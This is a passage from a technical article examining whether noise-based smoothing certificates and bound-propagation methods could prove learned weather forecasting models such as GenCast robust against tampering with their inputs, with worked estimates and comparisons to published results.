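The first term is the change that a straight line with slope G would produce. The second accounts for the variance that line doesn't explain. The user finds the certified radius by trying values of r until the total reaches e. Because the worst shift points along the gradient, the radius depends on the gradient's length but not its direction, which would take far too many runs to estimate for a high-dimensional input.

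How much the gradient helps depends on the model. Take again a spread of 1.5 K and a tolerance of 3 K. If the smoothed forecast changes by 1.5 K for a shift of s, the straight line explains all the variance, and the radius grows from 1.27s to 2s. If the gradient is zero, the radius is 1.39s. A gradient of about 0.95 K per s gives no gain, because the exponential model that the variance formula already allows for has that slope. For Easton, with a shift of 0.1 and noise of the same size, the variance alone gives a limit of 0.66 °C, and adding the gradient lowers it to the true value of 0.5 °C.

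The weak point is that users have to estimate C and G from a finite number of runs. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that their confidence intervals become exact only as the number of runs grows without limit, but they report that the approximation is very accurate from about 10,000 runs. It could still fail for the model with the million-degree error in a half-space. The true standard deviation of that model's output is at least 1,000 °C, but most samples of 10,000 runs would miss the half-space and give a much smaller value. Percentile certificates do not have this problem, and a known limit on the outputs reduces it for the mean.

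### Certificates for one number at a time

Zhang and Frank tested their method on rotated handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network that predicts the angle of rotation from 784 pixels. Their full method uses the mean, variance, gradient and known range of the angle. On 100 test images with a tolerance of 10°, it certified an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing and 0.090 for their method without the gradient, each at its best noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.210 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel by less than 1% of that range. The full method certified all 100 images, whereas α-smoothing failed on 6 at its best noise level and on all 100 once the noise level s reached 0.5.

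The smoothed network was also accurate. At a radius of 0.15, the full method gave a certified prediction within 10° of the true angle for 95% of the images, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two methods define their "success probability" of 0.9 differently. For α-smoothing it is the probability of an acceptable output, while for Zhang and Frank it is the confidence that the bound is correct.

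Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed model, with s = 0.5 and 95% confidence intervals. On 18 images, the attack could not move the angle by more than 10°, even with changes far beyond the certified radius. On the other 82, it needed changes averaging 3.4 times the certified radius, so most certificates were conservative. But on two images it succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of it, so those two certificates were false. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error and note that it is within the 5% their confidence level allows. An attack can reveal only some of the false certificates, so the true number may be higher.

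Their second task, also with one output, was to estimate a person's age from a photograph. They used an existing network without retraining it and allowed a tolerance of 6 years. The average certified radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the 100 photographs. They used 5,000 runs per photograph, half the number for which they call the approximation very accurate. The best noise level was extremely high, at three quarters of the full range of a pixel. A network that predicts nearly the same age for every face at that noise level would also have a large certified radius, so the radius is hard to interpret without the smoothed network's accuracy at the same noise level.

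Scoring image quality is another regression task with one output. Noise in the image can hide the flaws that the network should detect, so *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) instead adds the noise to 512 features computed inside the network, then applies the median certificate to the score. The resulting scores had correlations with human ratings up to 30.9% higher than those of earlier certified methods. The certificate is sound for changes to the features, but converting it into a radius for changes to the image requires treating the first part of the network as linear around the image. Real networks are nonlinear, so that radius is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

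*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) also draws on the median construction, for models that output a single continuous value for an image. In the α-smoothing paper, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues proposed a certified benchmark for locating a camera from a picture it took, where the output is a short list of numbers. They suggest that a user might accept an error of half a metre in a scene 100 m across.

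### Tasks with more outputs

Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and label it. Each detection has five outputs, four for the corners of the box and one for the label. They certified limits on each output separately and then took the worst box within those limits. If this box still overlapped the true one well enough and the label could not change, they counted the detection as certified.

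Chiang and colleagues tested the object detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs, with s = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36. At these values, the median stays between roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. They put a separate denoising network in front of the detector. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form one function. Average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects with false detections, fell from 48.7% before smoothing to 32.0% after it, and the certificates guaranteed only 4.2% under attack. Without the denoiser, the smoothed score was 9.5% and the guaranteed score was 0.4%. Two detectors that were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing had lower guaranteed scores, below 2%.

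An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so the certificates were probably very loose, although a stronger attack might have lowered it further. The procedure used 2,000 noisy runs per photograph and so required 2,000 times as much computation as a normal detection.

A task closer to weather forecasting is predicting where a vehicle will go next from its recent path. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, smoothed two models for this task, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. The output is a set of K possible paths, each with T time steps and D numbers per step, for a total of K × T × D values. They averaged 20 noisy runs and measured the prediction error under attack. They left computing certificates to future work, so the results are evidence of empirical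 robustness only.

Some of the improvements were large. On German roundabouts, an attack that could move the observed path by up to 0.25 m raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Adding noise of 0.25 m to the observed positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 m. When Schumann and colleagues instead added noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and also trained the model with that noise, the error fell to 0.49 m. For left turns in a driving simulator, smoothing lowered the same model's error under the same attack only from 0.66 m to 0.64 m.

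Smoothing can also make a model worse. On the roundabouts, every version of smoothing raised Trajectron++'s error on unaltered data from 0.12 m to at least 0.30 m. Heavy noise in the control inputs, without retraining, raised its error under attack to 10.6 m, about twice that of the unprotected model. ADAPT did best with light noise in the control inputs, which also slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered roundabout data. Noise in the control inputs follows the way a vehicle can move, and it seems to suit some models much better than noise added independently to each position, but the standard theorem assumes independent noise in every input value. A certificate for noise in the control inputs would apply to limited changes in those inputs, not in the observed positions.

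### The smoothed model carries the guarantee

All these certificates apply only to the model with noise added to its input. Suppose the toy model forecasts 45 °C for Easton whenever its two inputs fall in a tiny circle near their original values, and behaves normally everywhere else. Noisy inputs almost never land in the circle, so the median forecast and its certificate barely change. An attacker who moves the inputs into the circle still gets a forecast of 45 °C from the base model. Even the RS-Reg theorem for an unsmoothed model covers only single runs with added noise, not the run on the exact input.

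A weather centre that wanted this protection would have to publish the smoothed model's forecast, because the certificate does not cover the base model's forecast. It would also have to test the smoothed model's accuracy separately, since the base model's track record does not apply to it.

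## Could noise-based certificates cover an input as large as the atmosphere?

The smoothing bound does not depend on the number of input values or, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, on the model's architecture, so it applies to GenCast without modification. Nobody appears to have published how much noise a useful certificate would need for a weather model, how many forecasts it would take, or whether the resulting forecast would still be good. The estimates below are original calculations from published figures, with GenCast's input rounded to 10 million values.

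### How much noise the attacks would require

The unit is again the standard deviation of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues estimated it by running GenCast one 12-hour step at a time and comparing the results with the analyses, so one unit is roughly the typical error of a 12-hour forecast.

If every value changes by 0.25% of a unit, the L2 norm of the change is 0.0025 × √10,000,000, or 7.9 units. The norm is 2.5 units at 0.08%, where the attacks on wind and temperature typically reached the extreme-weather benchmark, and 1.6 units at 0.05%, which was more than enough for the attacks on rainfall.

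Suppose the event "Easton stays below 30 °C" has a probability of 0.999 under noise of level s. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, so the event remains more likely than not under the noise for every change to the input smaller than 3.09s. To cover a change of 7.9 units, s must be 7.9 / 3.09, or about 2.6 units on every value. The smaller changes need noise of about 0.8 and 0.5 units.

Those figures are based on a literal reading of the attack's cap. A looser reading fits the published detection rates better. Under that reading, the norm is more than 220 units, and the certificate needs noise of more than 70 units, or about 32 units even for the 0.05% attack. The feasibility of a certificate against this attack therefore depends heavily on the cap's exact meaning, which the published description leaves unclear.

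Ordinary analysis errors are much larger than either version of the attack. Certifying against a change of 0.1 units in every value, which has a norm of 316, requires noise of about 102 units. Certifying against a change of one unit in every value, which is no more than the normal uncertainty in the background, requires about 1,000.

The noise is always far larger than the change it protects against. When s is 2.6 units, the noise as a whole has an L2 norm of about 8,100, a thousand times the size of the 7.9-unit change. A different kind of noise would not help much. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021 for any noise distribution symmetric around zero. For 10 million inputs and a probability of 0.999, the limit implies that the noise must be at least about 630 times as large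 as the change.

GenCast's full-resolution version has sixteen times as many grid points. The same change per value then has four times the norm and needs four times the noise, about 10 units instead of 2.6. But averaging over 16 neighbouring points cuts independent noise to a quarter, so the broad features of the weather map are as visible as before. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts this argument, which Cohen and colleagues made for large photographs. The network still has to learn to do the averaging.

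### Limits on the change to each value

A user may prefer to limit the change to each value instead of the L2 norm of the whole change. Noise-based certificates are very weak for such limits when there are many inputs. With s at 1 unit and a probability of 0.999, the L2 radius is 3.09 units for any number of inputs. If all 10 million values change by the same amount, that amount must be less than 3.09 / 3,162, or about 0.1% of a unit, to stay within the radius.

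Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of independent noise cannot avoid this. Their proof uses a base model that depends only on the sum of its d inputs. If every input changes by h, the sum changes by dh. Independent noise partly cancels, so noise with standard deviation s in each input gives the sum a standard deviation of only s√d. The sum therefore shifts by h√d/s standard deviations. Because the sum of many independent values is close to normally distributed, whatever the distribution of each one, the largest h that a certificate can cover shrinks as 1/√d. For the Lq norms with q above 2, which lie between the L2 norm and the per-value limit, the radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q).

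Their formulas also show how much a better choice of noise could help. For a yes/no event with a probability of 0.999 and s at 1 unit, noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution can certify a change of at most 0.7% of a unit per value. Normal noise achieves 0.1%, so replacing it with other noise of this kind could improve the result about sevenfold at most. The ceiling is 0.33% for the family that includes normal and Laplace noise. Uniform noise certifies less than 0.00004%.

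Correlated noise also has this problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) considered noise that guarantees robustness for every base model when each input value can change by up to a fixed amount. They proved that, for 99% of the input values, the variance of this noise must grow in proportion to the number of values. They conclude that in large images the noise eventually overwhelms the picture. Both results concern proofs that use only the model's output probabilities, so a proof that examines the network's weights could do better.

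### How many forecasts the proof would take

In practice, the probability of 0.999 must be a lower confidence limit. If all n noisy forecasts agree, the 95% limit is 0.05^(1/n), which determines the certified radius.

| Forecasts, all in agreement | Certified radius | Noise needed for 0.25% per value | Noise needed for 0.08% | Noise needed for 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.57s | 5.0 units | 1.6 units | 1.0 units |
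| 1,000 | 2.75s | 2.9 units | 0.9 units | 0.6 units |
| 3,000 | 3.09s | 2.6 units | 0.8 units | 0.5 units |
| 100,000 | 4.01s | 2.0 units | 0.6 units | 0.4 units |

Extra forecasts help less and less. Going from 3,000 to 100,000 lowers the required noise by less than a quarter. To cover the 7.9-unit change with noise of 1 unit, a user would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ forecasts, all in agreement. Disagreement also shrinks the radius, from 1.57s to 1.33s if one forecast in 50 gives the other answer.

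If the 5% risk of error is split among 5 million yes/no events, one for each value in the output state, the radius from 50 forecasts falls from 1.57s to about 0.50s. With 1,000 forecasts, it falls from 2.75s to 2.09s, and about 18,400 forecasts would restore a radius of 3.09s. Certifying the whole map therefore takes roughly six times as many forecasts as certifying one town, if the forecasts agree on all 5 million events.

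Learned models are fast enough for a few thousand runs. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) used SFNO, a design from Nvidia, to run a 7,424-member ensemble of 15-day forecasts starting on each day of the summer of 2023. Each starting date took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), or about a minute and a half of one GPU's time per forecast. On the same machine, 3,000 forecasts would take 18 minutes and 18,400 just under two hours, but 2 × 10¹⁵ would take over 20 million years. GenCast would be slower because it refines each 12-hour step in 40 passes through the network.

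Image classifiers take much less compute to certify. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 runs each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Running 100,000 forecasts for a single weather analysis would take about 2,600 GPU-hours at the speed of the huge ensemble. *RRISE* proposes to avoid most of the runs by training a second network to predict the smoothed model's output probabilities, then calibrating its predictions on known cases. The resulting guarantee holds for most inputs that resemble the calibration cases, but a record-breaking storm, for which a user would most want the guarantee, may not resemble them.

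### Events are easier to certify than averages

Meteorologists often use the mean of an ensemble, but a certificate for the mean is nearly useless at these radii. By Zhang and Frank's variance formula, a change of 3.09s could move the mean by about 118 standard deviations of the noisy outputs. If the noisy forecasts for Easton had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the certificate would allow the mean to move by 59 °C.

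The median gives a much tighter bound. At the same radius, it stays between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the noisy forecasts, or within 1.5 °C of its original value if those forecasts are normally distributed.

Even with the gradient added, the variance formula gives no useful limit on the change in the mean forecast unless the model is almost perfectly linear. If a straight line explains 99% of the variance in the noisy forecasts, the remaining 1% could still include a rare, extreme response, so the limit is about 15 standard deviations, or 7.5 °C. Lowering the variance formula's limit to 1.3 standard deviations requires a noise level equal to the norm of the input change, so covering a change of 7.9 units takes noise of 7.9 units instead of 2.6.

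A yes/no event avoids the problem because one noisy forecast, however extreme, can change the count of forecasts that predict the event by only one. A forecasting centre would do better to certify "no heat warning for Easton" than the average temperature there.

### Why existing ensembles are not certificates

Weather centres already run ensembles, but the small number of members is one obstacle to deriving a certificate from them. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares ensembles of 50 members from ECMWF's physics-based system, 64 from three learned systems and 32 from a small version of GenCast. Even if its members were valid noisy runs, an ensemble of 50 would certify a radius of at most 1.57s.

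The members of the 7,424-member ensemble in *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) are not valid runs, because the theorem requires independent draws of noise from a known distribution. Their starting states come from bred vectors, which researchers make by adding a small disturbance to a forecast, letting it grow, scaling it back and repeating, so that the fastest-growing patterns dominate. The final size is 0.35 times the model's typical error at 48 hours. The method both adds each vector to the analysis and subtracts it, so the members come in pairs, and 29 separately trained copies of the network add further variety.

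Each copy of the network gets only 128 bred vectors for an input of about 77 million values, so an attacker's change will almost certainly have a large part that no combination of those vectors can reproduce. The proof also requires calculating how much the vectors' distribution overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, which is impossible because nobody can write down the probability density of a bred vector. Finally, the vectors depend on the atmospheric state they grew from, so tampering with the input could change the perturbations too.

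Meteorologists choose structured perturbations because independent noise at every grid point breaks the balance between winds and pressure, and the atmosphere, or a good model of it, quickly removes the resulting imbalance. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) added tiny random noise to a physics-based model and discarded the first six hours of each run, while the model adjusted. For learned models, it used Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that an ensemble version of Google's NeuralGCM starts with something close to independent noise at small scales, and that the differences between members at those scales shrink for several hours when they should grow.

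A forecasting centre would probably have to do the noisy runs for a certificate in addition to its normal ensemble. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) compared ECMWF's AIFS ENS, which generates its own spread, with ensembles made by perturbing the inputs of other learned models. AIFS ENS forecast extremes better for the same computing effort at every ensemble size from 2 to 50, so a centre has little reason to replace it with noisy runs.

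### Noise that resembles real errors

Background errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar, and noise can have the same correlations. Let B be the covariance matrix of the background error, which lists the variance of each value's error and how strongly each pair of errors varies together. If the noise has covariance s²B, the smoothing theorem still holds after a change of coordinates, and the certificate covers every change d for which

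√(dᵀB⁻¹d) ≤ r.

With shaped noise, the protected set is a stretched ball. For two neighbouring points whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and a radius of 1, shaped noise covers a change of up to 0.97 units at each point if both shift in the same direction, but only 0.22 units if they shift in opposite directions. Independent noise of the same level covers up to 0.71 units in either case.

Shaped noise therefore suits smooth errors better than tampering. Imgrund and colleagues did not require their attack to change neighbouring values similarly, so if it produces jagged patterns, it could be several times larger in this measure than in the plain L2 norm. Even with shaped noise, the certified radius is too small to cover ordinary errors. A typical background error has a size of √10,000,000, or about 3,162, in this measure, whatever the correlations. Noise as strong as the background error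 certifies a radius of 3.09, about a thousandth of that size.

Many assimilation systems also update B with the weather, because the background is less certain near a storm than in calm conditions. If the attacker's change alters B, it also alters the noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that certificates deteriorate in high dimensions when the noise level varies with the input, because the distributions for different noise levels barely overlap. With 10 million values, a difference of only 0.1% in the noise level moves the total squared noise by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, which is enough to tell the two distributions apart almost every time. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that certificates remain valid with a varying noise level if the level is constant throughout the certified region. A centre could satisfy that condition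 by using one fixed B for each calendar month, but B would then not reflect the day's weather.

### Less noise nearby, more far away

Tomorrow's temperature in Easton probably depends more on the weather within a thousand kilometres than on the weather on the other side of the world. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of dependence. It calls a model softly local if each output can depend on the whole input but depends mainly on part of it. For each region of the output, the method runs the model with weak noise on the relevant part of the input and strong noise elsewhere. The certificate covers input changes whose weighted sum of squares stays below a limit, and the weights are smaller where the noise is stronger.

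Suppose that the nearest tenth of GenCast's input gets noise of 1 unit and the rest gets 5 units. A change of 0.25% of a unit on every value then has a weighted norm of √(6.25/1 + 56.25/25), or 2.9, which is within the limit of 3.09 at a probability of 0.999. Uniform noise would have to be 2.6 units everywhere, including near Easton, to certify the same change. But unlike uniform noise, the weighted noise doesn't protect against every change with the same total L2 norm of 7.9. An attacker could put the whole change into the nearest tenth, where its weighted norm is still 7.9 and the certificate fails. The lower noise near Easton is therefore enough only if something prevents the attacker from concentrating the change, such as a firm limit on each value. The cap that Imgrund and colleagues used doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each variable's standard deviation over the whole globe.

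Localized smoothing can also limit how much one attack achieves in total. If warnings for Easton and for a town on another continent depend on different parts of the input, an attacker has to split the budget between them. Schuchardt and colleagues calculate the smallest number of outputs that stay unchanged under any single altered input, using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method. On image segmentation and on labelling the nodes of a network, they report better accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier methods. For weather, every region would need its own set of noisy global forecasts, so 20 regions at 3,000 runs each would take 60,000 runs. The benefit would shrink at longer lead times, because distant weather would have more time to reach each region.

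### Fewer dimensions

Another option is to add noise only along a few chosen patterns, such as the leading patterns of background error. The certificate then covers only changes made up entirely of those patterns. With 10 patterns and noise as strong as the background error, the certified radius of 3.09 is nearly as large as a typical error in those patterns, which has a size of √10, or about 3.2. With 10,000 patterns, a typical error has a size of 100, far larger than the certified radius.

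*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a restriction of this kind in network security. It adds noise to only a subset of the traffic features, and its theorem covers only attacks confined to that subset. A change of 0.05 to every feature in the subset has an L2 norm of about 0.19 to 0.26, which implies that the subset has only 14 to 27 features. Even with so few features, the norm exceeds the paper's certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The restriction seems reasonable where an attacker controls known features of the traffic, but it is harder to justify for the atmosphere, because data assimilation spreads the effect of one tampered observation over many grid values.

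A centre could instead simplify the input before it reaches the network, for example by replacing each block of 100 grid points with its average. Changes that cancel within a block then have no effect on the forecast, so the certificate covers them at any size, but any change that remains after averaging must still be within the certified radius. Averaging also reduces independent noise of 2.6 units to 0.26 units, which the network could probably tolerate. But on a one-degree grid near the equator, such a block is about 1,100 km wide, too coarse to show a hurricane.

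### Would the forecast survive the noise?

All these estimates assume that the event keeps a probability of 0.999 under the noise, which the attack results give reason to doubt. At the full cap, Imgrund and colleagues raised GenCast's temperature forecasts by 24.6 °C on average. If GenCast responded linearly to its input, noise strong enough to certify against that attack would scatter the forecasts with a standard deviation of 24.6 / 3.09, or about 8 °C. This holds for both readings of the cap, because the noise must grow in proportion to the attack. With that much scatter, an event such as "below 30 °C" reaches a probability of 0.999 only if the forecast is at least 24.6 °C below the threshold.

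Smoothing leaves the sensitivity of a linear model unchanged. It can help only if the attack exploits abrupt responses that the noise averages out, or if training with noise makes the network less sensitive. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on GenCast.

Other models vary widely in how they respond to independent noise. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added noise as large as each variable's natural standard deviation, which is probably far more than 2.6 background-error units for most variables. Microsoft's Aurora and the SFNO model mostly removed the noise and produced realistic weather. Huawei's Pangu-Weather also reduced it but drifted towards unrealistic fields. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. With ten times as much noise, the errors in SFNO's forecasts grew rapidly.

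A realistic field can still be inaccurate. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025), the storm's forecast track stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation and worsened from 20%. The model made the storm too weak at every noise level, including zero. Near-surface temperature has a global spread of 21 °C in Deng and colleagues' data, so 10% is about 2 °C. If the background error were 0.8 °C, that would be about 2.6 units, which is what the literal reading of the attack requires. This is mildly encouraging, but the result is for the track of one storm in one model, and the conversion differs between variables.

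A model that removes most of the noise can still be sensitive to what remains. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random noise in its first step, while patterns chosen for their growth increase from the start. Random noise always contains a small amount of those patterns, and a certificate needs so much noise that even this small amount may matter. Pangu-Weather also seems to need very weak noise to make a good ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) got better results from it with noise of 0.001 standard deviations than with the 0.3 that FourCastNet's developers had used. The 2 °C of noise in the Florence example is about 100 times the 0.001 level.

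Developers could train a weather model with noise, as they do image classifiers, but nobody knows how much forecast skill it would lose. No published study appears to have added independent noise of 0.5 to 2.6 background-error units to every input of GenCast, AIFS or AICON, with or without retraining, and scored the smoothed forecasts against the weather that followed.

Yesterday's forecast would be a natural standard for that test. A three-day forecast issued yesterday is valid for the same time as today's two-day forecast, and tampering that began today cannot affect it. If smoothing made today's forecast less accurate than yesterday's, a centre worried about sudden tampering could use the older one instead.

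## What can be proved by computing bounds through the network?

Bound propagation uses the network's weights, so the limits on noise-based certificates in high dimensions do not apply to it. The user gives a range for every input value, and the method computes ranges at the last layer that contain every forecast those inputs can produce. The method needs no noise, and the proof covers the original network rather than a smoothed version.

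### Intervals that grow at every layer

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value. Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the half-width of the output's interval is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The most common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP applies it to both limits.

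IBP computes the tightest possible intervals for each layer taken alone, but it loses information when layers are chained. Easton's forecast is 29.4 + 3a − 4b °C, and it changes by up to 0.7 °C when a and b can each range from −0.1 to 0.1. Suppose a network computes this forecast in two layers. The first produces a + b and a − b, which both range from −0.2 to 0.2. The second computes 29.4 − 0.5(a + b) + 3.5(a − b), which equals the original formula. IBP now gives a limit on the change of 0.5 × 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 °C. This limit assumes that both first-layer values can be at their extremes at once, which is impossible because a − b reaches 0.2 only when a + b is 0.

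The error compounds in deeper networks. Suppose each layer rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees around the origin, so that its outputs are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Eight such layers make a full turn, so the true range of each value is the same at the end as at the start. But if a and b both range from −1 to 1, IBP places each output of the first layer between −√2 and √2. These bounds enclose the tilted square of possible outputs in a larger upright square, which the next layer then rotates, so the intervals widen by a factor of √2 at every layer. They are 16 times too wide after eight layers and 65,536 times too wide after 32.

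Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, call this the wrapping effect, a term from the study of differential equations. They analysed layers that rotate n values at random and found that the intervals grow by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. The true range grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are. The weather model that Hsiang and colleagues certified holds 384 values per grid point in its inner layers. For n = 384 the factor is about 16, so eight random rotations would widen the intervals 3.6 billion times. A trained network mixes its values at every layer in a similar way, though its layers are not random rotations.

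Developers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow. Krukowski and colleagues note that IBP has produced the best results in such training, although it gives the loosest bounds. It fails on networks trained in the usual way. However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, however it was trained, there is a true statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

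### CROWN and the cost of nonlinearity

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids the wrapping effect by tracking how each value depends on the others. It works backward from the output to the input, replacing each value with a formula in terms of the previous layer's values. In the two-layer version of Easton, the formula simplifies to 29.4 + 3a − 4b, and the limit is exactly 0.7 °C. For the eight rotations, the formulas simplify to a and b. CROWN is therefore exact for any number of linear layers.

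A ReLU is linear if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph bends at zero, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Where the input is zero, this line is −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU's output, a gap of 1 when the input ranges from −2 to 2.

Suppose the toy model forecasts max(0, a + b) mm of rain for Easton and max(0, a − b) mm for Weston, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. The total forecast for the two towns never exceeds 2 mm. IBP bounds each town's forecast at 2 mm, so its bound on the total is 4 mm. CROWN replaces the two forecasts with the upper lines (a + b + 2)/2 and (a − b + 2)/2. Their sum is a + 2, because b cancels, so its bound is 3 mm. CROWN removes half of IBP's 2 mm excess by keeping the dependence on b, and the remaining 1 mm comes from using straight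 lines. In a deep network, the excess from one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes the next lines looser.

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest final limit. Another remedy is to cut the input set into pieces and bound each one separately. Cutting the square of inputs into quarters lowers the limit on total rainfall from 3 to 2.5 mm, and further cuts bring it closer to 2 mm. But halving the range of each of d inputs gives 2^d pieces, which is four for two inputs and far more than any computer could handle for 10 million.

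Other methods also take more time to give tighter bounds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists Taylor models, which use polynomials instead of straight lines, as tighter but requiring more computation. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which works forwards and is also exact for linear layers. It adds a new error variable at each ReLU whose sign is uncertain, so the amount of computation grows with the number of uncertain signs, which depends on the input.

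### One number per layer

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. In the L2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any change, and ReLU's constant is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For the eight rotations this bound is exact, because a rotation preserves the length of any change and so both the product and the true constant are 1.

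The product of the layers' constants is a loose bound when different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles input a and halves input b, and the next halves a and doubles b. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. For eight such layers it is 256. Brau and colleagues call this estimate overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. They favour networks built from layers whose constants are at most 1, which yield a certificate from a single run. They also point out that attention layers, which many large networks contain, have no finite constant, unlike other standard layers.

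Building a smaller Lipschitz constant into a network tightens the certificate, but it also restricts what the network can represent and, beyond some point, makes the forecast worse. If its cap is read literally, the GenCast attack had an L2 norm of up to 7.9 units of background error. To keep a forecast within 1 °C under such an attack, a network needs a constant of about 0.13 °C per unit, compared with 5 °C per unit for the toy model. That limit applies every day, including days when a slight shift in a front determines whether the afternoon is hot or cool. If the atmosphere responds more sharply than the limit allows, the network cannot reproduce that response.

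### Certificates for networks that solve one equation

The first applications in physics were to much smaller networks, called physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN represents the solution of one equation for one starting state. It takes a time and a position and outputs the solution there, such as the speed of a flow. Developers train it to make the equation's residual small, usually at a finite set of points, then compare it with a conventional solver at other points.

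*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) proved limits on the residual at every time and position in the problem. The residual contains derivatives of the network's output, so the paper's method, ∂-CROWN, first computes linear bounds on the derivatives and then combines them to bound the residual. The first bounds are usually too loose to be useful, so the method finds the part of the domain with the largest gap between the certified limit and the sampled values, cuts it into pieces, and bounds each piece. It repeats this up to two million times.

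Random sampling can miss a network's largest errors. One of the four test networks models a pollutant that spreads through groundwater and sticks to the soil. Its largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points but 21.09 at a million, because the larger sample included a region where the network had failed to learn the equation. The certified limit was 21.34, so no untested point can have a much larger squared residual.

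For this network and one other, the certified limit was within about 1% of the largest sampled value. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the limit was 0.103 and the largest sampled value was 0.018. For the Schrödinger equation, the limit was about seven times the largest sampled value.

The four residual certificates took between 3 and 28 days to compute on a laptop processor, while the three networks with a reported training time had trained in less than 25 minutes. The Burgers network has 8 hidden layers of 20 neurons, or about 3,000 parameters. After nearly three hours, its certified limit was still 13, over 700 times the sampled value. In the same time, IBP only got the limit down to 2,780.

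Cutting the domain into pieces worked because a PINN has so few inputs, which in these four problems were one time and one position. The certificates hold for every time and place, but only for a fixed starting state. A weather centre also needs to limit the effect of errors in the starting state, and these certificates do not do that.

### Exact proofs for very small neural operators

A neural operator resembles a weather model more closely because its input is a whole field. In a Fourier neural operator (FNO), each layer splits the field into waves, multiplies the longer ones by learned weights, discards the rest, and adds the weighted waves back into a field. A second branch processes each point separately.

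*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) uses the fact that all these steps are linear once the weights and the grid are fixed. A single matrix can then replace the wave calculation, and with ReLU between the layers, the whole network is piecewise linear. Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints, can in principle decide exactly whether any input in a stated set breaks a rule.

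Baheri and Laguna Peralta trained ten FNOs, with 85 to 117 parameters each, on an equation for a substance that drifts, spreads and decays along a line. The large input set contained every starting concentration between 0 and 5 whose neighbouring values did not differ too much. The first rule was that the total amount of substance must not grow by more than a small tolerance. Z3 found inputs that broke this rule in all ten networks, and in seven of them its violation was worse than any found by gradient search or random sampling.

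The second rule was that no concentration may be negative if the starting values are all at least 0.1. Z3 proved this for two networks, found counterexamples for five, and ran out of time on three. Both proofs were for networks without ReLUs. Gradient search found negative concentrations in all three unresolved networks, so the rule was false for them too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Z3 could prove a true rule for a network with ReLUs, even a tiny one. A network with 16 ReLUs can have 2^16 combinations of signs to check, and Brau and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large ones.

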